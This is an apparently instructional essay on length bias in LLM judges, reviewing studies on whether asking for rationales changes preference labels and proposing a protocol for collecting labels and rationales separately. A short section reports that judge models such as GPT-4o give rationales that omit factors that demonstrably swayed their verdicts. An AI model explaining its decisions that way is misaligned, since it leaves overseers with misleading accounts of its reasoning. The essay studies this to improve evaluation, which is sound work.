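Soumik ran the expansion and truncation pairs with the plain prompt and with more elaborate ones. The step-by-step prompt required a full analysis before the verdict. The combined prompt also asked for scores on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. With that prompt, each judge saw every pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

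| Judge | b, plain prompt | b, step-by-step | b, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

GPT-4o changed the most. It had almost no preference with the plain prompt, but with the step-by-step prompt it favored the longer answer about as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with the plain prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 went from a slight preference for shorter answers to a slight preference for longer ones. Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. The average b across the five judges was +0.18 with the plain prompt, +0.30 with the step-by-step prompt and +0.33 with the combined prompt.

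With only 50 pairs, even GPT-4o's shift of 0.30 is uncertain. Because both prompts used the same pairs, the margin of error depends on how many verdicts changed. Assuming no ties, the 95% margin would be about 0.23 if 10 of the 50 verdicts switched sides, and the shift would be unlikely to be due to chance. If 18 switched, the margin would be about 0.32, and the shift could be due to chance. Soumik released the individual results, so others can count the switches.

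With the plain prompt, the judges were also asked to give reasoning with their verdict, but they did not have to write a full analysis first. The experiment therefore compares less reasoning with more and does not show how these judges behave when they write no rationale.

Soumik suggests that the elaborate prompts may lead judges to see the longer answer as more thorough. This seems plausible, particularly for the combined prompt, which asks about completeness and depth. A judge that must score the padded ice answer for completeness may add a point because it restates everything. On the truncation pairs, the step-by-step prompt changed each judge's accuracy by at most three pairs out of 25, so the judges did not become clearly better or worse at recognising a complete answer.

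Although more reasoning strengthened some superficial preferences, the step-by-step prompt reduced the preference for markdown over plain prose from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perhaps analyzing content draws attention away from headings and bold type, but not from extra sentences, because they look like content.

The elaborate prompts also raised some judges' agreement with people. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the human labels on 58.0% of 400 MT-Bench comparisons with the plain prompt, 65.2% with the step-by-step prompt and 69.5% with the combined one. On LLMBar, where the worse answer is often superficially appealing, the step-by-step prompt raised the model's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%. A developer who chose a prompt by agreement alone would pick one of these two elaborate prompts, even though both gave the judge a higher b.

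The step-by-step prompt may have raised b partly by changing how often the judge declared a tie. On MT-Bench, where the human labels contained 97 ties, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 98 with the plain prompt but only 14 with the step-by-step one. If the same thing happened on the expansion pairs, the judge was choosing a winner where a tie was correct. Fewer ties cannot fully explain the rise in b, because GPT-4o's ties on MT-Bench increased from 14 to 42.

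### Built-in reasoning and padded wrong answers

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They used the same prompt to test three small Qwen 3 models with and without "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

The padding test used RewardBench pairs with a verifiable right answer, and another model lengthened the worse answer in each pair. Consistency is the share of verdicts that stayed the same after this change. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, had an average consistency of 73.9% without thinking and 83.5% with it.

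| Category | Consistency without thinking | Consistency with thinking | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | 59.5% | 71.9% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Reasoning | 88.3% | 95.1% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

The accuracy columns, which come from ordinary RewardBench pairs without added padding, suggest another explanation for the improvement. A judge that is better at identifying the right answer may be less likely to change its verdict when the wrong one gets longer, even if its length bias is the same. The test also never lengthened the better answer, so a judge biased towards short answers would have looked robust.

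Some of the inconsistency was probably unrelated to length. With thinking turned off, swapping the order of the answers changed about 27% of the judge's Chat Hard verdicts and 24% of its Reasoning verdicts. Thinking made the judge more consistent in that test, and also when the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence about one of the assistants. Thinking seems to make this small judge more reliable in general, and its resistance to padding may be part of that.

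The amount of computation also suggests that the judge wrote some text with thinking mode off, possibly a short explanation before its verdict. Generating its output took between about a seventh and a quarter as much computation as in thinking mode, which is a lot for a single letter. If so, this is another comparison between less reasoning and more, but the result is in the opposite direction from Soumik's.

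### Changed verdicts in a larger dataset

Neither experiment shows how often asking for reasoning changes verdicts on ordinary answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate, using 12,249 comparisons of answers with citations to scientific questions from SciArena, a dataset of researchers' preferences. Four open judges saw each pair in both orders and answered with only a letter.

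A regression estimated how length was related to the verdicts, controlling for citations and for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B strongly preferred longer answers. The human researchers were 1.2 percentage points less likely to choose answer A when its length advantage increased by one standard deviation, but this difference was not statistically significant. Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one of the four judges trained specifically for judging, had a negligible length preference.

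Hou and colleagues then varied the prompt in two ways. In one version they asked the judges to reason step by step before choosing, and in the other they told them not to let length influence the choice. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same.

| Judge | Same verdict with reasoning | Same verdict when told to ignore length |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen3-30B | 90% | 98% |
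| Llama 3.3-70B | 88% | 97% |
| Gemma3-27B | 84% | 97% |

Hou and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the verdicts are largely stable. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a developer who wants unchanged labels would probably find Gemma's 16% change rate too high, since it amounts to about 3,900 of 24,498 verdicts.

The agreement rates don't show whether reasoning increased or reduced the preference for length, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, but they do put an upper bound on the net effect. These judges could not return ties, so each changed verdict moved one choice from the longer answer to the shorter one or the reverse. If every change favoured the longer answer, b would rise by twice the share of changed verdicts. For Gemma, reasoning could have moved b by as much as 0.32 in either direction, so a shift as large as GPT-4o's in Soumik's test would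 be possible.

The limit is much tighter for the instruction to ignore length, which changed at most about 3% of any judge's verdicts and so could have moved b by only about 0.06. That one added sentence cannot have removed much of Gemma's and Qwen's strong preference for longer answers. This agrees with the small effect Yang and colleagues found when they told Llama 3.1-70B to avoid specific biases.

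### Fixing the evidence before the score

A judge asked for its reasoning can write whatever supports its first impression. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a stricter procedure against two ordinary ones. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B. Each judge compared two summaries of the same document, which in most experiments were paraphrases written by the same model.

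In the first procedure, the judge chose a summary and explained its choice in two to four sentences. The criteria-guided procedure added instructions to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.

In the evidence-first procedure, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, without giving a verdict, and supported every note with a passage from the document or a summary. The judge could not revise the notes afterward. It then scored each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, using only the notes. The totals determined the verdict, which the judge justified in one sentence that referred back to the notes.

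To test for verbosity bias, Tapwal and colleagues added fluent but redundant text to one summary and measured how the verdicts moved. Their main measure, which they call anchoring, is

anchoring = F / (F + O + T)

F is the increase in the share of verdicts for the padded summary, O is the increase in the share for the other summary, and T is the increase in the share of ties. If a share falls, its increase counts as zero. The table gives the range across the five judges.

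| Procedure | Anchoring | F, in percentage points | Explanations that echo the padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief explanation | 0.35–0.70 | 4–11 | 30–55% |
| Criteria-guided | 0.90–0.97 | 9–14 | 48–70% |
| Evidence first | 0.00–0.18 | 0–2 | 15–26% |

The anchoring scores make the effect look larger than it is. A score of 0.97 means that 97% of the movement went towards the padded summary, not that padding changed 97% of the verdicts. F is more informative because it shows how many verdicts moved. In another test, where the summaries carried labels naming their supposed source, Qwen2.5-7B had an anchoring score of about 0.77 under the evidence-first procedure, although the underlying shift was only one percentage point.

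The evidence-first procedure did much better than the criteria-guided one, even when measured by F. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone without changing the facts gave almost the same pattern. But Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds. The ranges for the brief and criteria-guided procedures overlap, so the difference between them is less certain.

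It is also unclear whether the criteria-guided judges reasoned before choosing. According to the method description, they wrote notes and scores first, but the printed prompt puts the verdict before the explanation. If the judges followed the printed format, they gave the verdict first in both ordinary procedures, and the written reasons could not have caused the extra preference for padding. The list of criteria might have caused it, perhaps because redundant text makes a summary look more complete. If the judges wrote their notes first, the result would be closer to what Soumik found with the combined prompt.

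On pairs without labels or padding, the evidence-first judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of cases, compared with 71% to 84% for the criteria-guided judges and none for the judges that gave a brief explanation. Ties were usually right, judging by two human annotators who marked 94 and 92 of 100 sampled pairs as ties. However, a judge that almost always declares a tie will rarely favor padded answers, even if it no longer detects differences in quality. The study also compared summaries by a language model with much weaker ones made by extracting sentences, but it does not report those results separately for each procedure. Testing on truncation pairs would show whether an evidence-first judge still picks the better answer when there is one.

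Some other results are hard to reconcile. The judges that gave brief explanations never declared a tie in 5,000 verdicts without labels or padding. By the formula, they could get an anchoring score between 0 and 1 only if the padding made them start declaring ties, or if the padding test used different pairs. In the tests with labels, these judges chose the first of the two candidates at least 75% of the time, and swapping the labels did not reverse the preference, so the meaning of the labels cannot explain it. The evidence-first procedure is promising, but someone should repeat the experiment with larger judges before anyone relies on it.

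### Influences that rationales do not mention

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) suggests that a developer who searched judges' rationales for mentions of length, in order to discard the verdicts it influenced, would miss most of them. The study took 100 pairs of answers from each of two datasets, one of long explanations and one of creative writing, and attached irrelevant labels to the answers. Some labels attributed an answer to an expert, another person or a language model, and others dated it to 1950 or 2025.

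The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured answers labelled as new or as written by an expert. In their rationales, they almost never mentioned the labels and instead cited the quality of the text. The same answer could win or lose depending on its label, so those explanations were at best incomplete.

The study did not test length, which is harder to identify in a rationale than a date. A judge influenced by padding can call the answer thorough or detailed without mentioning its word count, as GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did with the reworded lists. A judge that prefers the hydrogen-bond answer would use the same words correctly. Tapwal and colleagues compared numerical representations of the text to count explanations whose language matched the padding, so their count can include legitimate praise. Searching for words like "thorough" can find pairs worth checking, but only a test that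 changes the length can show whether it influenced the verdict.

### When a rubric helps more than reasoning

Reasoning helps a judge apply a standard, but it may not help much if the judge does not know which standard to apply. Jayarao and colleagues compared thinking mode with written rubrics on RewardBench. Thinking helped the 4-billion-parameter model more than rubrics did on most categories. On the safety items, where a judge often has to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, rubrics raised its accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while thinking raised it only to 87.7%. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, rubrics raised accuracy from 71.6% to 84.5%, and thinking made almost no difference.

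The rubrics had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers wrote a separate one for each type of item. For dangerous requests, they stated in the rubric that the right response was to refuse, which gave the judge much of the answer. The smallest model did slightly worse with the rubrics than with the plain prompt. Still, a developer whose judge mislabels one category might first try to define that category better, since a short definition takes less work to write than thousands of rationales.

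A rubric can also include a criterion against padding, like the repetition criterion in the ice example. In their rubrics for one group of items designed to test length bias, Jayarao and colleagues instruct the judge to penalise padding that adds no value. They did not test this instruction on expansion pairs, so its effect on length bias is unknown.

### Why the results disagree

Differences in the answer pairs may explain much of the conflict between Soumik's results and those of Jayarao and colleagues. In the thinking-mode test, one answer was wrong, so a judge that reasoned carefully could find the error and disregard the padding. An expansion pair contains no such error, so a judge that must analyse both answers at length has to write about some other difference, and the extra sentences are the easiest one to find. If this is right, reasoning could make the same judge better at rejecting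 long wrong answers but more inclined to reward padding when both answers are right.

This would also fit the evidence-first results. A judge that has to quote a passage to support each note will find little new to note in a sentence that repeats an earlier one, so its notes on the two summaries should be similar.

Other results are harder to explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been unaffected by the step-by-step prompt because it already reasons before answering, but Llama 3.3-70B has no built-in reasoning and hardly changed either. Wang and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1-8B scored answers to RewardBench's reasoning problems one at a time, its accuracy was 70.2% with reasoning and 81.9% without, even though a judge could check the answers to many of those problems. Perhaps a brief explanation commits the judge to a score but is too short to include any checking, though nobody has tested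 this directly.

None of these studies compared all four formats (no rationale, verdict first, reasons first and built-in reasoning) using the same judge and the same expansion and truncation pairs. Developers can run that comparison on the judge they use. If one verdict in five switches sides between two formats and there are no ties, about 300 expansion pairs are enough to estimate the change in b to within 0.1.

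## Collecting rationales without altering the labels

If writing rationales changes a judge's verdicts, a developer who wants both labels and rationales has to collect them carefully. Label contamination is any change in the stored labels caused by asking for rationales or using them. It includes changes in a label's confidence and in which items stay in the dataset, so it can occur even if no verdict changes.

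Labels that change when a judge is asked for reasons are not necessarily worse. Reasoning makes some judges more accurate, so a developer may want it before every verdict. The developer is then choosing a different judge, which can be tested for length bias like any other. The problem arises when someone requests reasons for another purpose, such as auditing, and assumes that the labels will stay the same.

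### Four ways to change a label

Reasons written before the verdict can influence it. Experiments by Hou and colleagues and by Soumik show this effect, but whether it favours longer answers seems to depend on the judge and the prompt.

A judge's rationale for one item can also affect its verdicts on others, either because it labels several pairs in one conversation or because a developer puts collected rationales into its prompt as worked examples. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tried such examples when using Google's PaLM 2 to choose between two summaries. Its agreement with human choices was 78.0% with no examples, 77.4% with one and 76.8% with two. Sampling error could explain a drop that small, but adding eight examples without rationales lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%, so examples can change many labels. Examples that praise thoroughness might push the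 judge towards longer answers, although nobody seems to have tested this.

A single rationale can also make a soft label overconfident, as Wang and colleagues' measurements of spread showed. If a judge slightly favors longer answers and always writes its most likely rationale, every label can show the longer answer as a near-certain winner. If rationales were sampled at random, the average label over many pairs would stay about right. This effect on length bias is only an inference from the mechanism.

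An annotator who has to give reasons may prefer the answer that is easier to defend. They can point to many sentences in the padded ice answer, but the short one is good because it leaves those sentences out. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets with human explanations, describes a similar difficulty with highlighting. In a dataset of personal attacks, annotators cannot highlight the words that make a comment harmless, because the label is based on the absence of abusive words. "Nothing needed adding" is a good reason for choosing a short answer, but it is similarly hard to illustrate. No study cited here shows that this makes annotators choose longer answers. Having to explain a choice could equally make them read more carefully and notice the padding.

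Finally, a developer may drop items with poorly written rationales. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 labels, the longer answer won 550 times. A quality filter keeps 90% of the rationales that defend a longer answer but only 80% of those that defend a shorter one, because rationales for shorter answers tend to be brief. If the developer drops the labels along with the rationales, 495 labels favoring the longer answer and 360 favoring the shorter one remain. The longer answer's share rises from 55% to 58%, although no verdict has changed.

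e-SNLI, a dataset in which people explain whether one sentence follows from another, used 56 templates to catch uninformative explanations. Annotators redid the flagged items, but the explanations still largely followed 28 templates. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that some tasks naturally produce formulaic explanations, so a formulaic explanation doesn't prove that the annotator was careless. In preference data, a filter might also flag "both are correct, but this one is shorter" as a template. It is unknown whether real filters disproportionately remove labels that favour short answers, but developers who keep the discarded items can check by counting those labels.

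### Eight designs

The next table compares ways to collect labels and rationales. Costs are relative to asking a judge model for a verdict alone, once in each answer order. They are based on the averages that Lee and colleagues report for summaries, 830 prompt tokens and 61 rationale tokens, and on GPT-4's 2023 pricing, when a generated token cost twice as much as an input token. Rationales are often longer today, and prices differ.

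| Design | What the label depends on | Cost | What the rationale is good for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | The question and answers | 1 | There is none | In *Constitutional AI* (2022), soft labels collected this way worked much better than hard ones |
| Verdict-first | The question and answers, plus the request for reasons | 1.15 | Spotting doubtful verdicts | No clean comparison with verdict only |
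| Separate-call rationale | The question and answers | About 1.6, with one rationale per pair | Auditing and explaining a finished label | The label cannot change, by construction |
| Reasoning-first | One rationale | 1.15, or 2.2 if the pipeline sends the prompt twice | Reading the text that the verdict followed | Lee and colleagues found 0 to 1.4 points more agreement with people |
| Several rationales, averaged | All the sampled rationales | About 6 with five samples | Seeing how far the judge's reasons vary | Agreement fell by 1.8 to 5.2 points in the same study |
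| Evidence fixed before scoring | The notes the judge can no longer edit | Three turns, with eight notes per pair | Tracing a score to a passage | Tapwal and colleagues found less response to padding, but very many ties |
| Rationale from another annotator | The first annotator's judgment | A second reading of the item | Finding labels that others would dispute | Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer the same annotator where possible |
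| Rationales for a random subset | The question and answers, if the reasons come in separate calls | About 1.06 for a tenth of the pairs | Estimating which reasons occur in the whole dataset | The sample is representative by design |

None of these designs prevents a judge's built-in reasoning from affecting the label, but requesting the rationale later in a separate call still keeps that request from affecting the label.

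Every design in the table involves a trade-off. If the judge reasons before giving its verdict, the rationale is at least part of what produced the verdict, but asking for it can change the label. Asking for the rationale afterwards leaves the label unchanged, but the rationale may have little to do with how the judge reached its verdict.

### When the label depends on reasoning

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* describes a reasoning-first pipeline in detail, including its prompts. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains on preference labels from a model instead of from people.) The basic prompt contained instructions, a text and two summaries, and ended with "Preferred Summary=". Lee and colleagues took the probabilities that PaLM 2 gave to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1. They repeated this with the summaries swapped and averaged the two results, which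 gave a soft label such as 0.6 for the first summary.

To add reasoning, they replaced the ending with a request to consider coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality and to explain which summary was better. They then sent a second prompt, made up of the original one, the model's explanation and the usual ending, and read off the probabilities as before. Because the explanation is in the context of the call that produces the verdict, this isn't a separate-call rationale, even though it takes two calls. A label is protected when that context contains neither the rationale nor the request for it, however many calls the pipeline makes.

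| Task | Short instructions, without → with reasoning | Detailed instructions, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 76.1% → 77.5% | 77.4% → 78.0% |
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% → 69.1% | 67.6% → 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.4% → 70.6% | 70.1% → 70.1% |

The figures show agreement with human choices on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, so each has a sampling error of about 0.8 points. Reasoning helped a little with the short instructions and hardly at all with the detailed ones. Agreement can also stay the same while many labels change, if roughly equal numbers become right and wrong. Many of the harmless-dialogue labels with detailed instructions could therefore have changed without affecting the last figure in the table.

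Lee and colleagues did not test whether reasoning made the judge favour longer summaries, but one of their experiments provides indirect evidence that it may have. They trained one model on labels from the short prompt without reasoning and another on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning. People preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after adjustment for length, so part of its advantage may have come from writing more. However, the two prompts also differed in their instructions, and the detailed one explains at some length what good coverage is, so reasoning may not have caused the extra length.

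*Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, had already reported overconfident labels. It used a language model to label 182,831 pairs of answers for harmlessness. The prompt contained the conversation, a principle such as choosing the less harmful answer, and the two options. The model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" became soft labels. These were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that an answer given a 70% chance of being the better one was in fact better roughly 70% of the time.

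*Constitutional AI* reports that when the model was asked to think step by step first, its text usually stated outright which option was better, and the probabilities used as labels moved close to 0 or 1. Models trained on those labels learned to give more extreme responses. The developers therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% improved the results slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% improved them further. The paper gives no numbers for these improvements.

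To see why clamping helps, consider what a label asks of a reward model. With the logistic function introduced earlier, a soft label of p asks for a difference in scores of

W(A) − W(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A label of 0.97 trains the reward model to score the two answers about 3.5 apart. Clamping the label to 0.60 reduces that gap to about 0.4, so a wrong label does much less damage.

Clamping does not recover the information lost when the judge wrote a rationale. If nearly every probability was close to 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label is 0.40 or 0.60, whether the case was close or obvious. Clamping also doesn't change the winner. If writing the rationale led the judge to choose the padded ice answer as more thorough, that answer still wins by a smaller margin. Clamping is useful for repairing an existing dataset, but a developer who needs soft labels does better to collect them without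 a rationale.

The alternative is to sample several rationales for each pair and average the probabilities. Suppose five rationales lead to probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.85 and 0.20 for answer A. Their average is 3.00/5, or 0.60. A pipeline that sampled only one rationale could have stored a value as high as 0.95 or as low as 0.10. Clamping each value to between 0.40 and 0.60 before averaging would give 0.52, which understates the preference.

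Five samples still give only a rough estimate. The five values have a standard deviation of about 0.41, so their average has a standard error of 0.41/√5, or about 0.18. Reducing that to 0.05 would take about 70 rationales for a pair like this one. Averaging doesn't remove length bias either, because a judge that usually favors the longer answer in its rationales will also favor it in most of the sample.

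Lee and colleagues found that averaging over several rationales lowered agreement with people on summaries. A single rationale written at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its likeliest next token, gave 78.0% agreement. With 16 rationales, agreement ranged from 76.2% at temperature 0.3 to 72.8% at temperature 1.0, where the model's choices are much more random. Using four rationales instead of 16 changed these results by no more than 0.4 points.

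The comparison does not show that averaging itself does harm, because the averaged rationales were sampled at higher temperatures than the single rationale. Lee and colleagues suggest that those temperatures may have produced worse reasoning. The measure also rounds each soft label to a choice, which discards any indication that a case was close. A fairer test would compare an average with single rationales at the same temperature and check the calibration of both. Until someone runs that test, there is little reason to pay six times as much for labels that a judge may supply directly without a rationale.

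### When the rationale comes after the label

Asking a judge model for its rationale in a separate call almost completely prevents the request from altering the label, because the pipeline has already stored it. However, the model has no memory of the first call, so it rereads the two answers and argues for the verdict it is given. If it were given the opposite verdict, it would probably argue for that instead. A developer can test this on a sample of pairs. If the rationales are equally convincing for either verdict, they are weak evidence of why the judge chose as it did.

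Tapwal and colleagues propose a more formal measure, which looks at explanations whose verdict has not changed. They show the judge the same two summaries with and without misleading labels, keep the items on which it reaches the same verdict both times, and compute how far the two explanations differ:

δ = (1 − cos(e₁, e₂)) / 2

Here e₁ and e₂ are numerical representations of the explanations, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The result, δ, is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for the greatest possible difference. To test the effect of length, one could pad the losing answer, keep the pairs in which it still loses, and compare the rationales given before and after padding. Because a language model words its reasons differently on each run, one would also need to measure δ between two runs on unchanged pairs. A larger δ for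 the padded pairs would suggest that the rationale responds to length even where the verdict does not.

When asked for reasons in the second call, a judge may contradict its stored verdict. One test by Tapwal and colleagues gives the judge false labels first and then reveals the true ones, to see whether it revises its decision. Asking for reasons gives the judge a similar opportunity to revise. The pipeline should flag the disagreement and keep the original label, because overwriting it would make the design reasoning-first for exactly the items on which reasoning changed the verdict. A person can review the flagged items later, ideally along with a random sample of unflagged ones, so that corrections aren't limited to pairs where the judge contradicted itself.

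Reviewers can still use these rationales to spot a factual error or see that the judge misread the question, and users can read them to learn why a label is defensible. However, the rationales cannot show that length had no influence on the label.

Fixing the evidence before scoring makes the rationale easier to trace, but the label then depends entirely on the notes. The high rate of ties in Tapwal and colleagues' experiment suggests that this method can change many labels, so a developer should compare it with the plain judge before adopting it.

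### When people write the reasons

It is harder to keep a request for rationales from affecting human annotators' labels, because people remember the request. An online form can lock each label before asking for reasons, but after the first item annotators know they will have to explain their choice. Those who want to write less can then start choosing labels that need less explanation.

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) measured the effort involved in asking people for both a label and a rationale. They recruited 178 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 200 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with three workers per sentence. The rationales were highlighted words, not free text.

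| Task | Seconds per sentence | Agreement on labels | Overlap between rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 140.6 | 0.74 | – |
| Rationale only, for a label already given | 110.3 | – | 0.78 |
| Label and rationale | 263.1 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Label agreement is reported as Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several annotators and equals 1 when they always agree. The drop from 0.74 to 0.70 is consistent with the rationale distracting people from the label, but it is weak evidence. With 200 sentences, the sampling error on each value is about 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Joshi and colleagues also removed workers who submitted empty or otherwise careless responses, which may have hidden a larger effect.

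Pay is another possible explanation. Workers received $0.25 for a label and $0.35 for a label with a rationale, which is 40% more money for 87% more time. They may have hurried when they had to write a rationale as well. At the measured times, these payments come to about $6.40 and $4.80 an hour, although the paper reports that everyone earned at least $16 an hour. The recorded times may therefore include breaks, and the ratio between them is probably more reliable than the times themselves.

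Collecting labels and rationales separately need not take longer. A label and a rationale took 250.9 seconds in two separate tasks and 263.1 seconds in one combined task. The difference is small, but it removes saving time as a reason to ask for both at once.

If someone other than the labeller writes the rationale, that person may not agree with the label. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that an annotator who is unsure about somebody else's label can offer only a hypothesis or a guess. They recommend having the same person supply both where possible, and otherwise asking the explainer whether they agree with the label. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) had annotators explain labels they had chosen themselves, partly because people with different backgrounds may disagree about the right label. Annotators could also call a sentence neutral,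 so nobody had to justify a sentiment they did not see. Preference forms need a tie option for the same reason.

Developers can follow this advice, which protects the rationale, and still use a separate task to protect the label if the same annotators return for a second session. In the first session, they label a whole batch without being asked for reasons. Later, they explain a random sample of their own labels and can say if they have changed their minds. The developer keeps the first label and records any change. Annotators will have forgotten some of their reasons by then, so the rationales are partly reconstructions. The method also works fully only once, because annotators will expect the follow-up in the next batch.

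In most existing preference datasets, annotators are asked for their reasons along with their choice. The written justifications in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) average 483 characters. A language model was used to classify the factors annotators mentioned. Factors close to the dataset's quality criteria appeared in 90.1% of the justifications, style in 5.9%, and agreement with the user's views and similar factors in 1.4%. According to the paper, this suggests that the instruction to focus on substance worked.

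The instruction may instead have changed what annotators wrote. Someone who has just been told that style should not matter is unlikely to report choosing an answer for its style. *The Silent Judge* found that judge models fail to mention factors that demonstrably affected their verdicts, and people may do the same.

The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), limited justifications to one or two sentences, and their average length fell to 215 characters. About 31.2% contain a keyword related to verbosity, compared with 49.4% for correctness, but the keyword count does not distinguish praise for detail from complaints about padding. The multilingual justifications average 144 characters and mention every criterion less often, which the paper attributes to their brevity.

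Limiting justifications to two sentences reduces the work of defending a choice, so annotators may be less tempted to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Neither analysis compares these labels with labels given without a written justification, so the effect of writing one remains unknown.

Quality control of rationales should apply only to their text. In CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions with explanations, the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" appears as the explanation for 529 different items, probably because one annotator kept reusing it. The sentence should be discarded, but whether that annotator's labels are wrong needs a separate check. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend a second stage in which other annotators edit weak explanations instead of discarding them. This suits preference data well, as long as the editors cannot change the labels.

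When a study has to exclude annotators, releasing the data both with and without them lets others check whether the exclusions affected the results. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues did this after excluding 185 of their 929 annotators, mostly because of mismatches in demographic information.

### A randomised check

To test whether asking for rationales changes the labels, a developer can ask for them on a random half of the pairs. Suppose the developer randomly splits 2,000 pairs of answers into two groups of 1,000. The annotator gives only a verdict in the first group and a verdict with a rationale in the second. There are no ties, and the longer answer wins 58% of the pairs without rationales and 64% of the pairs with them.

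The difference is 6 points, and its standard error is

SE = √(0.58 × 0.42/1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36/1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 10.3 points. Since chance decided which pairs went into which arm, a difference in the quality of the answers is an unlikely explanation. The request for rationales very probably changed the labels, and it moved about 60 in every 1,000 towards the longer answer on balance.

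This does not show that the labels with rationales are worse, because giving reasons may have helped the annotator notice useful detail in the longer answers. To find out, the developer can include expansion and truncation pairs in both arms. If the longer version also wins more expansion pairs when the annotator gives a rationale, asking for rationales has increased the preference for padding. If the only change is better accuracy on truncation pairs, asking has probably made the annotator more careful.

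A judge model does not remember earlier runs, so it can judge the same pairs in both formats, which gives a more precise estimate. If a fifth of the verdicts change, 1,000 pairs give a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 2.2. About 1,900 pairs would be enough to estimate the change to within 2 points.

Human annotators do remember, so each person should be randomly assigned to a single arm. Verdicts from the same person also resemble one another, which makes the result less precise. With 20 people in each arm and 50 pairs per person, a correlation of only 0.02 between one person's verdicts raises the standard error from 2.2 to about 3.1 points. The 6-point difference would then be borderline statistically significant.

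The comparison must include every pair assigned to each arm. If annotators skip hard items more often when they have to explain their choices, excluding those items reintroduces selection bias. A result near zero must also be reported with its confidence interval, because a comparison with 1,000 pairs per arm could miss a change of three or four points.

### A protocol

The following procedure is for a judge model whose labels will be used for training. It produces rationales that a person can use, while keeping the labels the same as they would have been without them.

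1. Choose the judge before collecting anything. Test the plain prompt on expansion and truncation pairs, and decide whether to allow built-in reasoning. Store the exact prompt, the model version, the temperature and the reasoning setting.

2. Collect verdicts without asking for reasons. Start a new conversation for each pair, show the answers in both orders and save the probabilities if the provider discloses them. Store the raw output for each order, the order itself and the length of both answers. A soft label is the average of the two probabilities after converting them to refer to the same answer.

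3. Freeze the labels. Write each one to a file that later steps can read but not change, with an identifier and the time. Do not put rationales into the labelling prompt as examples unless you intend to collect every label again.

4. Draw the pairs that will get a rationale at random, for instance a tenth of them. Store the random seed and the chance each pair had of selection. If you also want rationales for close or surprising verdicts, collect them as a second group and keep it apart, since it will not be representative.

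5. Ask for each rationale in a new call that states the frozen verdict. For a tie or a label near 0.5, ask for the best point in favour of each answer instead of a defence of one. Store the prompt, the full text and the fact that the rationale came after the verdict. If the judge objects to the verdict, store a flag.

6. Check the rationales, and remove or edit only the text. Keep the original version and the reason for each change. Then compare how often rationales survive when the longer answer won and when the shorter one did. A gap shows which kind of verdict the surviving rationales over-represent, even though the labels are all still there.

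7. If anyone proposes to ask for reasons with the verdict, run the randomised check first. Decide beforehand how large a change in the longer answer's share you would accept, such as 2 points, and use enough pairs to detect it. Store both sets of verdicts, including those from the format you reject.

8. Deliver the labels and the rationales as separate files that share identifiers. Include a note saying that the judge wrote the rationales afterwards and that they may not describe how it reached its verdicts.

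For human annotators, the second session replaces the separate call in step 5, and a random draw of people replaces the random draw of pairs in step 7. The form should also record how long each label and each rationale took, because people who label faster once they have to explain their labels may have stopped thinking about them.

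## Training on the labels and the rationales

A developer who has frozen the labels and stored the rationales can train on either or both. Labels that slightly favor padded answers can produce a model that pads nearly every answer, because later stages of training magnify small differences in score. Rationales add information about why the judge preferred an answer, but they can also reveal the label or describe padding as a strength.

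### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose that the judge's verdicts follow this rule:

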